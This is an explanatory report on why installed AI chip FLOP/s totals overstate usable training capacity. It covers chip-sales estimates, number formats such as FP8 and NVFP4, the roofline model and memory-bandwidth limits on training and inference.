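# Why installed chip FLOP overstates usable AI training capacity

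## What does an installed FLOP/s total count?

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to an AI model, alongside data and the skill of its developers. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic AI models use. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies install these chips in data centres by the tens of thousands. Researchers and governments who want to know who holds the most compute usually add up the maximum calculating speeds of all the chips. That total is an upper limit, and training runs get a good deal less, by an amount that differs between owners.

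A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measure the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure how fast a chip can work. A chip's peak FLOP/s is the highest rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. It is roughly the number of arithmetic units on the chip, times the operations each can start per clock cycle, times the clock speed, so it assumes the units never wait. The peak also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and became the industry's standard for comparison, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on 16-bit ones. A company's or country's installed FLOP/s total is the sum of the peaks of all the chips it holds.

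### One step of training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables (matrices). The parameters determine how the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good. This takes many thousands of steps, each with the same four stages.

1. In the forward pass, each chip takes its portion of a batch of text and multiplies it through the model's matrices, layer by layer, until it has a prediction for every next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives one number, the loss, which is larger the worse the predictions were.
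2. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For each parameter it yields a gradient: how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly.
3. Then the chips exchange gradients. Chips that worked on different text hold different gradients, so they send them to one another over the network and average them.
4. In the update, each chip moves its parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts from the new values.

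When a model is too large for one chip's memory, the chips that hold its parts must also send each other intermediate results during the forward and backward passes, which adds traffic.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a training step happens in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter that handles a token takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many because it computes gradients for both the parameters and each layer's inputs. A common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a batch of one million tokens, that makes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step, which a thousand H100s running at their 8-bit peak would finish in 0.3 seconds. Real clusters take longer than the data-sheet peak implies because the arithmetic units idle while numbers arrive from memory, while gradients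 cross the network, and while the fastest chips wait for the slowest.

### From chip sales to a world total

No public register of AI chips exists, so analysts infer the stock from sales. The most detailed open estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number from revenue. It splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products among chip models, guided by executives' statements to investors, and divides each part by the model's estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, this yields about 541,000 Blackwell-generation B300 chips at roughly $43,000 each.

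The next step turns chips into computing power. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the institute divides each chip's 8-bit peak by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. The result is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak. A B300 comes to about 2.5 H100e, so the 541,000 chips make 1.37 million, with a 90% interval from 1.16 to 1.61 million. Doing the same for every chip in that quarter, with the estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, gives these sums:

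| Designer | Chips sold, Q3 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,030,000 | 2,370,000 |
| Google | 780,000 | 800,000 |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 390,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 130,000 |
| AMD | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| All five | 2,700,000 | 3,890,000 |

Nvidia sold 38% of the chips and 61% of the computing power, which is why a bare chip count is a poor guide.

Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia row and least confident in the Amazon row, which relies on indirect evidence. The Huawei row combines outside analysts' estimates. Even the Nvidia figures do not quite match the one good check on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell has about two and a half times the peak FLOP/s of a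 Hopper, using Huang's counts instead raises this part of Nvidia's total by about 8%, which is a small error by the standards of this field.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. That is about 4 × 10²² operations per second at 8-bit peak. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. Some errors cancel in the sum, but an error in the price assumed for a whole chip generation would not. The total includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025; if it takes two, about 12 million. The total also includes retired chips, though Epoch AI expects this to matter little while sales grow so fast. It leaves out chips designed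 by Microsoft and Meta, as Epoch AI notes.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chipmakers had sold roughly 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025, so if that rate holds for the cumulative stock over about the next twelve months, extrapolation gives a little over 40 million by autumn 2026. A second "20 million" figure is easy to confuse with the H100e one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, but that is a count of units.

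*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted individual clusters instead of chip sales. It found that the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%, but it covered only 10–20% of world capacity. Epoch AI's site-by-site survey, *AI data centers*, had reached an estimated 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites. Coverage is worst where owners are secretive. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain still. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e smuggled through 2025, and the median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. National shares are therefore less certain than the world total. Because so many of these comparisons use Epoch AI's data, agreement between them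 is also weaker confirmation than it appears.

Analysts still read the shares as a sign of who can build the strongest AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, so a developer without access to a great deal of it cannot repeat what the leaders do. Chips are scarce, and a few companies control their supply. On this view, owning a large share of the stock brings a similar share of the ability to train the next leading model, and therefore power over AI. Ownership looks concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and customs records suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Policy arguments use the same measure. The Institute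 for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that one drawback of selling Nvidia chips to China is that the sales would add to the country's total supply of advanced compute.

### From installed stock to usable capacity

Between the stock and the arithmetic that actually reaches a model lie several losses, and one identity puts them in order:

Usable training FLOP/s = chips × peak FLOP/s in the format used × share running × share assigned to training × goodput × MFU

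- Chips is the number of AI chips that the actor holds or rents.
- Peak FLOP/s in the format used is the data-sheet rate for the number format in which the run does its arithmetic, which need not be the 8-bit format behind H100e totals.
- Share running is the fraction of those chips that sit in a working data centre with power, and not in a warehouse or on a building site.
- Share assigned to training is the fraction of the running chips that train models, while the rest answer users' requests with finished models (inference) or do other work, such as choosing which videos to recommend.
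- Goodput is the share of a training job's scheduled time in which it makes progress that it keeps, so crashes and repeated work lower it.
- MFU, or model FLOPs utilization, is the arithmetic that the model needs per second of training, divided by the peak FLOP/s of the chips in use.

The first two factors multiply to give the installed stock. The other four are fractions, so they can only reduce it, and because they multiply, moderate losses at each stage compound into a large one. A fleet with several chip types needs a separate calculation for each type before the results are added.

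MFU here is measured only over the time when the job is making progress. An average over a whole run, including crashes, already contains the goodput losses, so multiplying it by goodput would count them twice. The factors also depend on one another, because a higher peak speeds up training only if the rest of the machine can keep up. If a developer switches to a number format with twice the peak but the chips' memory keeps the run at its old speed, MFU halves and the model gets the same amount of arithmetic per second as before.

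### The stock, the run and the model

People discussing compute shares tend to conflate how much compute exists, how much of it a single training run can use, and how capable the resulting model is.

The installed total is far larger than the capacity any one developer can put into a training run. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak 8-bit performance, the world's stock at the end of 2025 could in principle have done that much arithmetic in about three and a half hours. No one could have used it that way, because the chips belonged to many owners, most were busy with other work, and they were spread across data centres around the world. xAI's two large sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, together held around 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than 3% of the total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e,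 but that figure covers its research and its service to users as well as training.

Ownership tables do not settle the second claim either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts it under the cloud companies that own the chips. Training time also matters. A run's total FLOP is its usable rate multiplied by its length in seconds, so a developer with a smaller cluster can partly make up for it by training longer. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, citing an earlier Epoch AI analysis, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, 40% to more chips and 27% to better chips.

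The third claim needs still more information, because a model's quality also depends on the data, the training methods, and how much compute went into experiments before the main run. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, yet in May 2026 its lab, Google DeepMind, looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding work by AI agents. This doesn't show that compute shares are irrelevant, because Google's share covers the whole company, not just the lab. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and part of the rest goes to products such as recommender systems. Google owned roughly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI could not say whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI had more to work with.

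## Does the number format change how much compute there is?

Counting the same chips in a different number format gives a different compute total. An H100's peak FLOP/s is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and the peak of the GB300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, is six times as high in 4-bit as in 16-bit. The higher figures represent training capacity only if developers can train good models at such low precision and if doing so actually speeds up training.

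### What each format keeps

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, and the rest hold the mantissa, which is the number's significant digits. The exponent bits determine how large and how small the format's numbers can be, and the mantissa bits determine how precisely it can represent them. The last column below shows what 2.7 becomes in each format.

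| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.70000005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.703 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2.699 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2.5 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision, while FP16 is more precise than BF16 but covers a smaller range. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more range and the other with more precision. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

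Most numbers in a language model are much smaller than 0.5, so plain FP4 would round them to zero. Chips avoid this by giving small groups of numbers a shared multiplier, called a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia report, describes the company's version, NVFP4, in which each block of 16 numbers shares one 8-bit scale. Dividing by the scale turns the largest number in the block into 6. If the largest is 0.03, the scale is 0.005, and 0.012 in the same block becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is converted back to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Including the scale, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number. MXFP8, the 8-bit format that shares a scale across each block of 32 numbers, takes 8.25.

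Halving the width roughly doubles the peak because a chip can move only so many bits into its arithmetic units per clock cycle, and half-width numbers arrive twice as fast. Multipliers for short mantissas are also much smaller, so designers can fit more of them into the same area. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive the H100's 16-bit peak from its design: 132 processor blocks × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s). In FP8 each block does twice as many operations per cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, from a chip research firm, gives these peaks in TFLOP/s:

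| Format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | none | 10,000 | 15,000 |

The doubling from one format to the next is a design choice more than a law. Nvidia gave the GB300 three times as much 4-bit as 8-bit throughput, and kept its 8-bit and 16-bit throughput the same as the GB200's. The H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s in full FP32 because that work runs on its general-purpose units. Packaging also affects the peak, and the B200 and B300, the versions Nvidia sells for eight-chip servers, have peaks 10% below those in the table.

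### Sparse peaks and total processing performance

Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, both marked with an asterisk and double the figures above. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's specification page, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the ordinary values are half. In sparse mode the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the doubled figure assumes that two in every four parameters are zero. Ordinary pretraining uses dense matrices with hardly any exact zeros, so the doubled figure doesn't apply. The figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 peak and the dense FP8 peak. An analyst who uses 3,958 as the ordinary 8-bit peak will estimate twice as much peak 8-bit compute as the owner has.

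Total processing performance (TPP) is meant to compare chips without choosing a format. Epoch AI defines it as peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the format. US export rules use it as well. Companies that apply for a licence to export AI chips must add up the TPP of every chip in the order, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. With peaks in TFLOP/s, the sums are:

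| Format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (× 16) | 15,824 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| FP8 (× 8) | 15,832 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| FP4 (× 4) | none | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Apart from rounding, the choice of format doesn't change the TPP of the H100 or the GB200, but only because their peak FLOP/s doubles each time the width halves. The GB300's FP4 peak more than doubles, so its TPP is 50% higher in FP4 than in the wider formats.

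The number format can change which chip is better value. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 the GB300 had 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB200 had 1.76 times. At a price of about $43,000, the GB300's figure is consistent only with its 4-bit TPP. Using its 8-bit TPP would lower the figure to about 1.55, making the GB300 worse value than the GB200 for a developer who trains in FP8.

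TPP also gives one 16-bit operation the same weight as two 8-bit ones. That suits a measure of how many bits a chip can process, but training a model takes the same number of multiplications in FP8 as in BF16. A chip with the H100's TPP but only 16-bit units would therefore have half the H100's peak for a developer who trains in 8 bits.

### Which formats training uses

BF16 was the usual format for years, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, still calls it standard practice. Large-scale training moved to 8 bits with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter Chinese model from December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel groups of parameters. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits DeepSeek with the first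 successful FP8 training at that size with a shared scale for each block of numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 report described FP8 training as widely adopted by September 2025. FP8 arithmetic is faster, and the Megatron Core paper estimates that the format also saves about 16 GB of memory per chip in a DeepSeek-V3 run.

These runs use 8-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications, but the chips keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32, as *SNIP* (2026) describes, following DeepSeek-V3. Each update is tiny, and FP32 is precise enough for such updates to accumulate. In E4M3, the next number after 2.75 is 3, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 2.75 would leave it at 2.75, even after thousands of updates.

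Four-bit training is harder because rounding errors are larger and can add up over trillions of tokens. For its 2025 report, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit NVFP4 and once in 8-bit FP8. The 4-bit loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit loss for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse in coding, at 56.67% against 59.52%, though Nvidia suspected that this gap was partly noise in the tests.

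Nvidia needed several techniques to get that far. One is stochastic rounding of gradients. FP4 has no values between 2 and 3, so ordinary rounding would always turn 2.7 into 3 and push the model the same way each time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 with a probability of 70% and into 2 with a probability of 30%, which gives 2.7 on average. Another technique mixes the numbers in a block before rounding so that one extreme value doesn't swamp its neighbours. Nvidia also kept some layers in BF16. When it put every linear layer (the layers that hold most of the parameters) into 4 bits, the last few layers caused training to diverge, meaning that the loss shot up instead of falling.

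The list of exceptions in the 12-billion-parameter run was long:

- the first two and last eight blocks of the model, or 16% of its linear layers, in BF16
- embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, normalization and attention, the step in which tokens draw on one another, in BF16 or FP32
- the master parameters, the gradients that the chips average, and the optimizer's running records in FP32.

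Later work uses 4 bits in some of these places. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) moves the first of the two main matrix products in attention to NVFP4. It keeps the second in BF16, because using 4 bits there reduced accuracy and saved little.

Nvidia then pretrained two large models in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used the format from start to finish. Nvidia tried switching it to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens, which improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any task. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion handle any one token. It trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. To measure the format's effect on the loss, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. The gap averaged below 0.4%. This is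 weaker evidence than the 12-billion-parameter comparison because the BF16 copies started from parameters already trained in 4-bit, and nobody has trained a BF16 version from scratch. The model became unstable late in the run, but so did a copy in BF16, which suggests the format wasn't the cause.

Some layers still seem to need higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several recipes and trained on 1 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of its BF16 counterpart, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model finished less than 0.81% above. Both kept the last 15% of their layers in BF16. When the researchers quantized every layer of the smaller model, it diverged after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the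 ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so short tests of 4-bit training can mislead.

Much less is public about the strongest closed models. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* mentions a rumour that OpenAI used 4-bit training for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, but found no documentation of it. The evidence suggests that FP8 mixed with BF16 and FP32 is common at large scale, and that 4-bit pretraining works for models with hundreds of billions of parameters when developers keep the sensitive parts in higher precision.

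### How much faster training gets

A run that mixes formats has no single peak. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, combine the peaks according to how much arithmetic runs in each format:

Effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum over formats of (FLOP in that format ÷ peak in that format)

Suppose a GB300 does 85% of its arithmetic in NVFP4 and 15% in BF16. Its effective peak is about 8,600 TFLOP/s, or 57% of the 15,000 on the data sheet, and the BF16 arithmetic takes just over half the time. If instead the forward pass, a third of the arithmetic, runs in NVFP4 and the backward pass runs in MXFP8, the effective peak is about 6,400 TFLOP/s, only 1.3 times the 8-bit peak.

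Real gains have been smaller still. On isolated multiplications of large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues found that a GB200 ran NVFP4 about 3.4 times as fast as BF16 and 1.9 times as fast as FP8, fairly close to the theoretical 4 and 2. They also followed a training run on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. During debugging, the team switched several times from a mix of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. The rate of arithmetic per chip stayed roughly constant, so something other than arithmetic was evidently limiting speed. MFU still rose because its denominator, the chip's peak speed, is lower for BF16.

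Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, described training its model Inkling 2 Small on the GB300 in *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, a November 2026 post. The model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company used NVFP4 in the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8 in the backward pass, where a consistent rounding bias does more damage. In the company's largest jobs, pretraining ran 8% faster than it would have in MXFP8 throughout, although the chip's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. Even that gain required the company to relieve a communication bottleneck that the faster arithmetic had exposed. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores, ran 20% faster.

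### When a low-precision peak counts

Reinforcement learning gains more because much of it consists of running the model, where 4 bits are easier to use because nothing has to accumulate over thousands of updates. Smaller parameters also load faster from memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared the BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the Super model. Both solved 52.2% of the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. NVFP4 lost 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and gained 1.9 on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already stores the V4-Flash model's expert parameters in FP4. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) found that MXFP8 and NVFP4 sped up answer generation in reinforcement learning while the reward curves closely overlapped those of BF16, though it tested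 only a 30-billion-parameter model on eight chips.

For pretraining, a chip's 8-bit peak counts if the chip has native FP8 units and the developer's software uses them, with a deduction for the parts of the computation that stay in BF16. Some chips, such as AMD's CDNA2 generation used in the V4-Flash study, reach their 8-bit peak only with integers. Researchers have trained models with INT8, but the large published runs use FP8, so it is safer to count such a chip's 8-bit peak toward inference and its 16-bit peak toward training.

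Under the effective-peak formula above, a 4-bit peak counts toward pretraining only for the share of the arithmetic that runs in 4 bits. For a developer who trains entirely in FP8, it counts only toward inference and the answer-generating part of post-training. The H100 has no 4-bit peak to count, because its throughput tops out at FP8, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Developers can still store numbers in 4 bits on an H100 to save memory, but the chip must convert them before it multiplies. These rules give only the maximum gain, and the runs on GB200s and GB300s gained far less.

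### Comparing training runs

Formats also affect estimates of how much compute went into a given model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, applies no multiplier for precision, so it counts a 4-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as one FLOP each. This is reasonable for pretraining, because the experiments above suggest that a model learns nearly as much from an operation in FP8 or NVFP4 as from one in BF16, as long as the sensitive steps keep more bits. But two runs with equal FLOP totals may have needed quite different amounts of hardware. A developer who moved from BF16 to FP8 could report up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same number of days.

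The format matters more when Epoch AI can't count a model's operations from its design and data. It then multiplies the number of chips, training time, peak FLOP/s and an assumed utilization, usually 30–50% for large runs. For 10,000 GB300s running for 30 days at 40% utilization, this gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the BF16 peak, 5.2 × 10²⁵ with the FP8 peak and 1.6 × 10²⁶ with the FP4 peak. An analyst who used the FP4 peak for a BF16 run would overestimate its compute sixfold, while Epoch AI's margin for its most confident estimates is a factor of three in either direction. One of Epoch AI's examples is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single older Nvidia chip. Its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's matrix units, and these unknowns alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

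Assuming the same utilization in each format makes the problem worse. When a narrower format barely speeds up a run, as on the 6,144 GB200s, an estimate that uses the format's higher peak but keeps utilization at 40% counts operations that never took place. This affects recent models most, because their developers have the most formats to choose from and often don't publish which one they used.

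## When does memory bandwidth limit training?

A narrower number format raises a chip's peak, but it doesn't speed up a training run if the arithmetic units were already waiting for data. Within a single chip, they wait mostly for memory. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, each connected to it by a thousand or more wires. An H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between HBM and the processor, is 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). That delivers about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers a second, while the processor can do 989 trillion BF16 operations a second. To reach its peak, the H100 has to do nearly 600 operations for every number it fetches.

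### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson published the standard method for working out which limit applies, the roofline model, in 2009. It has three steps.

1. Count the operations in a calculation and the bytes it moves between HBM and the processor. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives the arithmetic intensity, in FLOP per byte.
2. Multiply the intensity by the memory bandwidth. The result is the highest FLOP/s that the memory can keep supplied.
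3. Compare that with the peak FLOP/s and take the lower figure.

Attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

A chip fetches data and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. Attainable speed rises with intensity, the number of FLOP performed per byte fetched, until it reaches the chip's peak. The threshold is the peak divided by the memory bandwidth. For an H100 in BF16, that is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Calculations below this threshold are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound. The threshold varies by chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 214 for the H100 NVL, a version with a lower peak and faster memory.

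Suppose a layer has a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, which takes up 34 MB in BF16. For each token, the chip multiplies the matrix by a list of 4,096 numbers and produces another 4,096. That takes 34 million operations and moves about 16 KB of input and output. The matrix itself has to come from HBM only once, whether the chip uses it for one token or for thousands. For T tokens:

FLOP per byte = (34 million × T) ÷ (34 million + 16,000 × T)

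| Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte | Attainable TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 106 | 11% |
| 128 | 120 | 404 | 41% |
| 345 | 295 | 989 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,365 | 989 | 100% |

With 4,096 tokens, this is a matrix multiplication of 137 billion operations on 101 MB of data. At peak speed, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the transfer takes 30 microseconds, so arithmetic is the limit. With one token, memory bandwidth is the limit, because the transfer takes 10 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03. These figures assume that the chip never fetches the same number twice, which is roughly true when software cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the on-chip cache.

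### Why pretraining is mostly compute-bound

Pretraining uses text that already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together, and most of its matrix multiplications do far more arithmetic per byte moved from memory than is needed to keep bandwidth from limiting them. In a 2024 pretraining test for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia shifted some of the power in each of 512 H100s from the cache to the processor, and the run went 4% faster. A faster processor would have helped little if it had been waiting for data from HBM.

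Narrower number formats don't necessarily change this. FP8 doubles the H100's peak but also halves the bytes per number, so a matrix multiplication still needs about 345 tokens to reach the peak. The GB300's 4-bit mode triples the FP8 peak but moves only 45% fewer bytes, so the same matrix needs about 710 tokens in NVFP4, compared with about 380 in MXFP8. Pretraining can still easily supply that many.

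Some parts of pretraining are still memory-bound. In the update at the end of each step, the chip reads and rewrites the FP32 parameters and optimizer state but does only about half an operation per byte. The update takes little time overall because it happens once per step, while the forward and backward passes do 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Memory bandwidth matters more in mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token passes through 8 of 128 experts, so the average expert handles only a sixteenth of the tokens. Each expert's matrices are also small.

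Siavashi and colleagues measured the effect on one H100 NVL while models read their prompts, which is much like the forward pass of training. Nvidia's profiler showed the processor 73–97% busy during ordinary matrix multiplications and 30–32% busy in Qwen3's expert layers. *SPAD* (2025) adds that reading also becomes more memory-limited when the text is very short, because the chip reuses little data, or very long, because attention strains the memory.

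### Why text generation is memory-bound

A model generates its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB in BF16. To generate one token of one answer, an H100 reads all 16 GB from memory, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, and does 16 billion operations, which take 0.016 milliseconds. An H100 working on one answer at a time therefore cannot exceed about 210 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

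Servers partly avoid this by generating many answers at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. But each answer also needs its own key-value cache of stored results for the tokens so far, and the chip rereads this cache for every new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the cache size for Llama 3 8B as 537 MB after about 4,000 tokens. With 64 answers in progress, the caches total 34 GB, twice the size of the parameters, and the intensity is about 23 FLOP per byte. Adding more answers can't raise the intensity above about 34 FLOP per byte, because cache traffic grows as fast as the arithmetic. At that intensity, an H100 would run at about 11% of its peak. Shorter answers have smaller caches, so large batches can bring generation closer to the compute limit, as *SPAD* found.

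Measurements show a similar gap between reading the prompt and generating the answer. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP for generation as for reading the prompt. When Siavashi and colleagues generated one to eight answers at a time, the profiler showed the processor only 6.5–12.7% busy with ordinary matrix multiplications. Even this overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix units process BF16 rows in blocks of 64, including any empty rows, and one to eight tokens fill only 1.6–12.5% of a block. After correcting for this, the useful arithmetic was at most about 1.6% of the peak, consistent with the 2.7% ceiling for eight tokens in the table above.

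### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning brings this limit into training because the model must generate the answers it learns from. The update resembles pretraining, but producing the answers is ordinary text generation and often takes most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, with long answers, over 90% of each step. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of the compute when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and names HBM bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

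*TAILROLL* (2026) timed a step with the same cap on length. Generation took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds, or 62%. Slow memory was only part of the cause, because chips that finish early stand idle until the longest answers are done and the update can begin. Better scheduling on the same chips cut generation time by 34% and the whole step by 22%. How much compute a developer loses in these ways depends on how much of its training compute goes to reinforcement learning.

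### The H200: the same processor with faster memory

Comparing Nvidia's H200 and H20 with the H100 comes close to a controlled experiment, because the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in memory and the H20 mainly in arithmetic. The H100 and H200 figures below are from SemiAnalysis, and the H20 figures are commonly published specifications.

| Chip | BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s | Corner, FLOP per byte |
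|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 |

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H200 has the same processor die as the H100, but six stacks of newer HBM instead of five older ones. If the roofline model is right, the H200 should run purely compute-bound work no faster than the H100, and purely memory-bound work 43% faster.

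*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) compared the H200 with a version of the H100 whose memory reaches only 2.4 TB/s, so the H200 had twice the bandwidth. Both ran at 700 watts:

| Task | H100 | H200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B pretraining, tokens/s | 30,271 | 34,107 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B inference, tokens/s | 2,191 | 2,418 | 10% |
| Image classifier ViT-L/16, training, images/s | 306 | 359 | 17% |
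| Image generator Stable Diffusion v2, training, images/s | 43 | 57 | 32% |
| Image classifier ResNet-50, training, images/s | 1,479 | 2,149 | 45% |

The pretraining result fits the theory fairly well. If the 13% gain came only from doubling the bandwidth, the H100 would have spent about 22% of its time on memory-bound work. The inference result doesn't fit, because generation should have gained far more than pretraining. Something else, such as the software, must have held it back.

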